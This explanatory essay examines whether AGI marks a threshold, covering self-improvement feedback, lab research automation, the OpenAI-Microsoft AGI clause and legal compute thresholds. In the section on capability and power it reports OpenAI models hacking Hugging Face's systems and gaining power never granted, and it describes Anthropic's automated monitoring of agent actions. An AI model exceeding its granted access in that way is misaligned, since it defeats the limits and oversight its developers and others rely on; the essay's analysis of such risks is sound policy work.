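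They estimate that software efficiency has tripled each year while research staff and computing for experiments have also tripled, so the return to research effort is about 1. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability, measured in ECI points, at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The observed gain is lower, at about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

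Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But they also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other inputs unchanged, this would lower the required gain to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. METR's note describes the calibration as "very loose", and its authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They expect the effect of capability on research to keep increasing, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence that next year's will also be below it.

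Burtsev (2026) derives a similar condition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. He multiplies the boost that better AI could give to research by the fraction that survives testing and reaches the next model, then divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later models, and if it is below 1, the improvement's influence fades.

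This boundary need not coincide with AGI, because it depends on the whole research operation, including its people and chips. A company could cross it with systems well short of AGI, or build AGI without crossing it. Fast progress does not show that anyone has crossed it, since more money and computing can also produce fast progress, and self-amplification may begin too slowly for anyone to notice. Companies may also cross it together when none would alone. For example, if each unit of gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of further gain there and 0.4 at the other, each laboratory is below 1 on its own, but the combined figure is 1.1.

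### What could slow the loop

Computing power is one possible bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A thousand automated researchers would still have to share the available computing power. Better reasoning might reduce the number of experiments they need, but an attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

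Some improvements in software also help only in larger training runs. In the extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Past progress therefore took place while computing was growing rapidly, and that growth may not last.

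Human work can be a bottleneck too. At Anthropic, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI does four-fifths of the work ten times as fast and people do the remainder at the old speed, the whole process is only 3.6 times as fast.

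Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider temporary "growth spurts" likely. Code that uses half a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency, and once AI has made that improvement, further progress has to come from elsewhere. Burtsev also finds that self-amplification can stop when a line of research runs out of easy improvements, and can resume when a new idea opens another line.

AI progress might also accelerate only in subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. AI research could then speed up sharply while AI remained unable to do many ordinary jobs. But a narrow system might discover a learning method that works more widely, so narrow progress could still lead to general progress.

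### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing. The research index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

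According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

This is a fast change in who does the work, but it doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed set of tasks instantly and had no effect on the others, the set would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller because people have to check its work.

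Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. It distinguishes between carrying out a specified task, designing an approach, and deciding which problems are worth solving. Code counts mostly reflect the first two. Some evidence on judgement comes from an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

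OpenAI's researchers are also using AI much more. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). But spending is an input, and like the other company figures, it does not measure whether new models improve faster than before.

A threshold set at fully automated research could also be crossed too late to serve as a warning. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. METR also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

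### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against a threshold. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They use "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat it.

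AI Snake Oil's essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb worked, and it changed world politics immediately. The essay predicts that neither will be true of AGI. It argues that no level of ability has special significance, and that a company's announcement that it had reached AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

Much of the argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, creating useful products and getting them adopted. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. To adopt it, firms have to train staff and reorganise their work, while lawmakers settle who is responsible for mistakes. Adoption took decades with electricity and computing.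 Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted.

Diffusion also makes the OpenAI Charter's definition hard to apply. When AI makes a task cheap, the task accounts for less of the economy's value and people move to other work, so "most economically valuable work" keeps changing. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run trials on patients. AI Snake Oil argues that laboratory tests of a system cannot establish this.

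Firms' experience so far fits slow diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. A system may be able to plan an experiment but not be allowed to order the materials. On this view, there is no level of capability at which humanity necessarily loses control, because people can keep restricting systems' power however capable they become. Companies have commercial reasons to supervise their systems, and regulation can strengthen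 those reasons.

Events in 2026 make this distinction look less secure. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, and gained power that Hugging Face never gave them. Capable systems can evidently find ways around the limits that people set, though this doesn't prove that control is impossible.

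Supervision at this scale also relies on more software. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people. Whether Anthropic's staff stay in control therefore depends on how well the automated systems select those cases.

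Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is safer whether an AI agent, a criminal or a burst pipe shuts them down. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens, they also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about AI and to avoid drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. Such measures, they argue, would do harm if AI turned out to be normal.

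Resilience has the practical advantage of not depending on a prediction of when AGI will arrive. It works less well for harm that is irreversible or spreads faster than people can respond. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

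*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that a slow start puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions or shows that it will remain normal. People had to redesign factories to make use of electricity, whereas a sufficiently general AI system could itself study a firm's procedures, write the software that connects it to old databases, test the result and train the staff.

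AI might do much of the work that delays its adoption, which is the most important reply to the argument from diffusion. Suppose adoption in an industry takes ten years, with six spent on integration and four on regulation, contracts and winning people's trust. If AI did the integration ten times as fast, adoption would take 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years. That is much faster but still not sudden, and the remaining delays would differ between industries. AI's effects would arrive suddenly only if those delays shrank too.

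*Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asking Nadella about another possible shortcut. If models can learn on the job, copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learn. A lesson from one accounts department would then be available in all of them, whereas people have to learn it separately. The company with the leading model could gain a growing advantage.

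For this to happen, systems would have to retain what they learn from experience, which AI Snake Oil described in 2025 as an open research problem. Firms would also have to let the model's owner pool lessons from their private business. If both conditions were met, experience with electricity would be a poor guide, because skill could spread between firms as quickly as a software update.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out a discontinuity. They doubt that AI can accelerate its own development without limit, but concede that they could be wrong and recommend early-warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, since a company could have AGI or strong research feedback, either one without the other. Burtsev's model supports this point.

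### AGI as a goal for research

A separate objection is that AGI makes a poor goal whether or not it is a threshold. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, name six traps that already affect the field and that talk of AGI makes worse:

- The shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things.
- Vague goals encourage bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards them.
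- Definitions present choices about which abilities are valuable as if they were purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck can decide which goals researchers adopt. Neural networks were out of favour for decades for reasons that proved mistaken.
- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for, which also makes it hard to test under normal operating conditions.
- People whom the technology will affect, experts in other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say.

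Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and involving a wider range of people in choosing them. Defenders of AGI could answer that the field just needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that the grid by Morris and colleagues avoids some of the traps, and they do not rule out further improvements. They still reject a single goal because it conflicts with pursuing many, and because people now attach utopian and dystopian claims to the word "AGI" however carefully researchers define it.

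Their objection to vagueness is convincing, and the September announcements illustrate it. The general goal they fall back on, supporting and benefiting human beings, is no more specific than AGI, although they point out that researchers have established ways to check whether a product meets people's needs. Even if AGI is a poor goal for research, it could still be a useful warning for governments, just as a town needs to know at what river level to evacuate though nobody aims for a flood.

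### What would show that a threshold exists?

A date for AGI's arrival can help even if capabilities improve gradually, because many organisations can use it to act at the same time. But AGI has no equivalent of the birth certificate that settles when someone turns 18. A river gauge is useful for flood warnings because everyone reads the same number and the warning comes before the water reaches the houses. Most definitions of AGI don't provide a measure that everyone would read the same way. A definition based on economic effects could provide one, but it would come too late to serve as a warning because the effects would already have happened.

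Some observations would help to decide between a threshold and a gradual passage. None would be conclusive on its own.

| What to observe | Would favour a threshold | Would favour a gradual passage |
|---|---|---|
| Progress when staff and computing grow no faster than before | Each generation of models brings a larger gain, sooner | Gains stay steady or shrink |
| Research productivity in controlled trials of successive models | Rises by 15% or more per ECI point | Stays well below that |
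| Areas that improve | Gains in programming spread quickly to work that is hard to check | Gains remain in programming and mathematics |
| Time firms need to adopt a new system | Falls from years to months in many industries | Falls mainly in software firms |
| Output and employment | Change sharply in many sectors within a year or two | Change one sector at a time |

The 15 per cent threshold is as uncertain as the calibration behind it. To improve that calibration, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's new figures include some of this information. Data on software efficiency growth would be especially useful because they could reveal an acceleration inside the laboratories before it affected the wider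 economy.

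## Who decides that AGI has arrived?

From 2019, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on when AGI arrived, so they had to agree on who would decide that it had. Both companies had a lot to gain or lose from that decision. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

### The AGI clause

The companies changed the arrangement several times. The table shows what the companies, the press or a court case have made public about each version.

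| Terms | Who declares AGI | Who checks | Test | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Nobody outside OpenAI | Nearly the Charter's wording | Microsoft's licence would not cover it |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI | Not published | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's access to new technology, possibly not before 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An independent expert panel | Not published | Microsoft's exclusive rights, share of OpenAI's revenue and access to research methods would end |
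| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Nobody named | Nobody named | None published | Nothing in the announced terms |

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). OpenAI said at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI, quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter.

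That definition has no test, so much depended on who applied it. OpenAI left the decision to the six members of its nonprofit board, according to VentureBeat. An early declaration would have favoured OpenAI, which could then have licensed AGI to others or kept it to itself. Microsoft would have gained from a late declaration and, Fortune reports, worried about a premature one. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. In the wording that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI excluded only the AGI system from the licences, which would have left Microsoft the older models, but Willison describes the clause as voiding all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

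In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement. According to Willison, it said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The test measures only whether the systems can earn enough to pay those investors. It probably made sense as protection for Microsoft, because OpenAI could not get out of the licence by declaring AGI before it could pay Microsoft's full return.

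A profit test made an early declaration difficult. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had earned $20 billion a year starting then, it would have reached $100 billion at the end of 2033. The test could still be disputed, because the *ability* to generate a profit has to be forecast, and the companies did not publish who would check the forecast. Microsoft may also have had less to lose from an early declaration than it seemed. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

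While OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating new terms, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, according to a press report that OODA Loop summarises. Each side's opinion of the technology matched its interest in the contract, so neither could have been a credible judge, even if both were sincere.

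OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October, including the expert panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived first, so it had much less to lose. OpenAI still stood to gain if the panel verified AGI early, because that would end its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft, though OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. Verification would also end Microsoft's access to the confidential methods behind the models, which would otherwise last through 2030.

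The panel could reject a declaration that came too early, but it could not act until OpenAI made one, so it offered no protection against a declaration that came too late. Neither company named the panel's members, explained who would choose them or published the test. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They did not say what the definition was.

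Two months later the condition seems to have disappeared. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement does not mention AGI, and the companies did not explicitly say that they had removed the clause. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone, but adds "as far as I can tell". Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, is more confident and concludes that the panel is gone too.

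There is strong reason to think the panel no longer has a role in the payments and the licence, which now have fixed end dates. The evidence is weaker for the research methods, because the April announcement covers only models and products, and the panel could still have a small, undisclosed role there. On the announced terms, neither company gains anything from an early or late declaration. When Brockman said in September that he thought AGI was here, no disclosed payment depended on whether he meant it as a formal declaration.

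### Why the companies preferred dates

The companies gave only general reasons for the change, such as certainty and greater predictability. The immediate cause may have had little to do with AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces the talks to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of those sales. The Decoder puts that share at 20 per cent.

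Even so, both sides would have reason to prefer a date. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year from 2026 until a panel verified AGI. It would pay $20 billion in total if the panel did so at the end of 2027, and $100 billion if verification took until the end of 2035. Each year of delay would bring Microsoft another $10 billion from OpenAI, so the two companies would have strong reason to fight over the panel's members, test and evidence. If the payments instead stopped at the end of 2030, the total would be $50 billion however fast the technology advanced, and a cap could lower it to $40 billion. Investors could also value such a debt more easily, which matters because OpenAI is reportedly preparing to go public, as Field mentions.

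But the 2019 clause would have kept AGI out of a commercial licence when the technology became most valuable and perhaps most dangerous, which a fixed date does not do. Under the April terms, if OpenAI releases a model in 2028 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft's licence covers it through 2032.

### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The aim is to avoid a race in which nobody has time for adequate safety precautions. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

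OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked this promise. To do so, it would have to conclude that a rival with good values and a serious commitment to safety was ahead and would probably succeed soon. OpenAI judges all of this itself, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to appeal. Forecasts for the whole field don't settle whether the promise applies, because it concerns one particular project.

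The AGI clause changed repeatedly because Microsoft had money at stake and could insist on new terms. The Charter's promise would require OpenAI to give up its own attempt to be the first to build AGI, and the competitor that would benefit has no contract to enforce. Since there is no outside judge either, the promise is mainly a statement of intent.

### An audit for definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for assessing definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. The user first grades a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

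- Could competent people test a system against it and agree on the result?
- Does it require ability across a broad range of areas?
- Is it explicit about whether a system has to be autonomous?
- Does it specify the group or standard for comparison?
- Do results remain comparable over time, even if someone revises the definition?

The user does not add up the grades. They then record, without grading the answers, who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, who has an interest in the verdict, and whether outsiders can verify or appeal it.

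The Charter's definition rates "partial" on all five criteria. According to the audit, an interested company wrote it, nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets it, and there is no appeal. OpenAI also has reasons both to announce AGI and to deny it, since announcing it can help the company raise money and denying it can help the company avoid regulation. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does better, with "high" ratings for its test, breadth and comparison group. But the same researchers also certify the results, so it too lacks an independent judge.

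The fifth criterion matters when a company postpones its definition, because a company is unlikely to fail a test it writes after building the system. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point.

Nobody has independently tested DAF-AGI. Its sole author, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did the scoring, and acknowledges that other people might not reach the same grades. For example, the Charter gets "partial" for testability because its threshold is measurable in principle, but it includes no test, so a second scorer could reasonably mark it "low". The audit is probably more useful than the grades, because there is usually a record of who certifies a result.

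### Four possible deciders

The audit's questions have different answers for a company board, a contract panel, a scientific body and a state agency.

| Decider | What it can examine | Its interest in the answer | Who can undo its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Everything, including unreleased models | Large: money and reputation | Usually nobody outside, unless a court steps in |
| Contract panel | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays the members | The parties, by changing the contract |
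| Scientific body | Public models, plus what companies agree to share | Mainly professional | Other scientists, by rejecting its reasoning |
| State agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Political, and sometimes military | Courts and the legislature |

A developer's board knows the most about its system and can decide the fastest. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to a mission as well as to a business, which made it a better choice than an ordinary company's directors. But it was still deciding whether its own company would be free of a costly licence.

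A contract panel can correct for that interest if neither side controls its membership and it is allowed to examine the system directly. It also needs a specified test, because a panel applying Chen and colleagues' standard to Astra and one applying ARC Prize's could reach opposite verdicts even if every member were honest. A private panel also serves only the parties, who can abolish it, as Microsoft and OpenAI may have done within six months of announcing theirs.

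A scientific body would have less reason to favour either answer, but it might be slow. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. Economists widely accept its dates, but it announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A similar delay would defeat a rule meant to apply before a company releases a system. The recession committee also works from public statistics, whereas scientists assessing AGI would need access to models that companies keep private. They would also need a generally accepted test, which the AGI Society lacked when it tried to assess Astra.

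A state agency could demand access, impose duties on companies that had signed no contract, and answer to the courts for its decisions. It would be the natural choice if the public had to live with the consequences. But a government is not neutral either if it wants its country's companies to lead or its army to use their systems. The agency could leave the testing to a scientific body and decide the legal consequences itself.

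Courts are less likely to address the question directly. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk accused the company of betraying a mission that included AGI, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn’t a technical case", The Information reported. She limited the trial to whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

Most governments have no leading AI company to inspect and would probably adopt a definition from abroad. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers", and cites an index of 19 Latin American countries, which produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. Governments in this position could still employ people to check whether a foreign definition suited their purposes, and could refuse later changes to it. Microsoft was able to renegotiate the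 AGI clause because it was a party to the contract, but a government that had copied the same definition into its own rules would have had no say when the companies changed it.

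## How do laws define the most capable AI systems?

Most legislators have avoided the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act and the newest state laws in the US define the most capable models by how much computation went into training them and, in some cases, how much money their developers earn. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 uses human ability as its threshold instead, and would ban any system that exceeds it across most domains.

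### The European Union's two categories

The AI Act's broader category is the general-purpose AI model, which shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The Act does not compare the model with people or specify how wide the range must be. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, gave a rough test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication, and if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computation its training used, because it is narrow.

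The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it, tell the firms that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever the leading models improve, and the most advanced models always meet it, however limited their capabilities.

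That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it, which often happens before training ends.

The provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence for this argument, which the Commission may reject. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users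 in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

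### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements.

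Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of a few causes, such as a model escaping its developer's control or giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. That phrase is one of the few places where the law compares a model with people, and it concerns a single dangerous skill.

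New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois' SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
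| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The revenue test spares universities and small companies, but it's a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model without facing California's heavier duties.

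### Working out a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

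Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. A model with 110 billion parameters needs 6 × (110 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, while one with 112 billion needs 1.008 × 10²⁵, just over it. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold.

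Nobody could tell the 110-billion model from the 112-billion one by using them. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure, a margin many times the difference between the two. Any numerical threshold, such as a speed limit, has this problem. It becomes serious only if developers aim for just below the threshold, or if the number stops tracking what the law is meant to regulate.

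### Why legislators use it anyway

Developers have to plan their training compute, so they can calculate it before they start. If 10,000 processors each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A regulator can check the developer's figure against electricity bills and chip purchases. Capability tests need a finished or half-finished model, and their results depend on who runs them and on the harness, the software used to run the model during the test.

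Epoch Capabilities Index scores rise steadily with training compute, which suggests that compute is also some indication of ability. Compute is expensive as well, so small developers fall outside the rules. At a hypothetical $2 per processor per hour, the run above would cost about $14 million, and one that reached California's threshold would cost about $140 million.

### What training compute leaves out

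The same amount of computation produces more ability every year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency triples annually. At that rate, a level of ability that required 10²⁵ operations when the AI Act became law in August 2024 would require only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. They also cite an estimate of tenfold annual growth, which would lower the figure to 10²³, the Commission's rough guide for calling a model general-purpose at all.

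A fixed threshold also covers too many models as companies spend more on training, because models that are no longer near the frontier cross 10²⁵ too. The European definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the best models, but the presumption does not, so it matches the definition less well over time. More providers will have reasonable grounds to rebut it, and more models below the threshold will deserve designation.

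Training compute also leaves out the computation a system uses while it works. A model can improve its answer by reasoning for longer or by trying several solutions and picking the best. A better harness can also improve results without adding to training compute, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", is probably the largest gap. Training a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European limit. Generating 2 trillion tokens of examples with that teacher, at two operations per parameter per token, would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on those examples would take another 2.4 × 10²³. Even if the operations used to generate the examples are counted, as the AI Act's preamble suggests, the student's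 total is about 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the limit. Yet the student may have acquired many of the capabilities that justified regulating the teacher.

Legislators have tried several repairs.

- *Updating the number.* The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to its definitions each year from 2027. But a lower number brings in more ordinary models and a higher one lets out more efficient ones, so no single number corrects both errors.
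- *Covering distilled models.* The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.
- *Regulating the developer.* Instead of classifying each model, a law could cover any company that spends more than a stated amount on AI research. That would catch the rich start-up without sales, and a company couldn't escape by splitting its work among smaller models.
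- *Using compute as a filter.* A regulator could use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and let tests of specific dangerous abilities decide what happens to them.

The last of these approaches makes the best use of compute, which is easy to measure and hard to dispute. Those qualities matter more in deciding whom to inspect than in deciding what is dangerous. The European system already resembles this approach, since the Commission can include models below the compute threshold and exempt models above it, though that depends on the Commission having enough staff to examine models that nobody has reported to it.

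### The bill that uses a human standard

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have banned any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also have banned any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

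The wording had changed by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their press release, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bills' definition in nearly the same terms. Neither account includes the phrase about easy modification.

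Both wordings set a lower threshold for superintelligence than AI researchers usually do. The September summary describes something closer to a fairly modest version of AGI. Clerk, the hypothetical office system, would probably have been illegal under that wording because it matches the median worker at most computer tasks.

Astra might have been too. A prosecutor could argue that its results in research mathematics, unfamiliar games, programming and writing amount to a broad range of tasks. The clause about modification would have made a defence harder, because changing the harness is an easy modification. Much depends on who counts as the "human", a term neither summary defines.

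| If "human" means | Wording of 3 September: matches or exceeds, broad range | Wording of 23 September: exceeds, most domains |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult | Astra probably covered | Unclear: depends on what counts as a domain |
| The median skilled worker in each field | Arguable | Not shown |
| The best expert in each field | Probably not covered | Almost certainly not covered |

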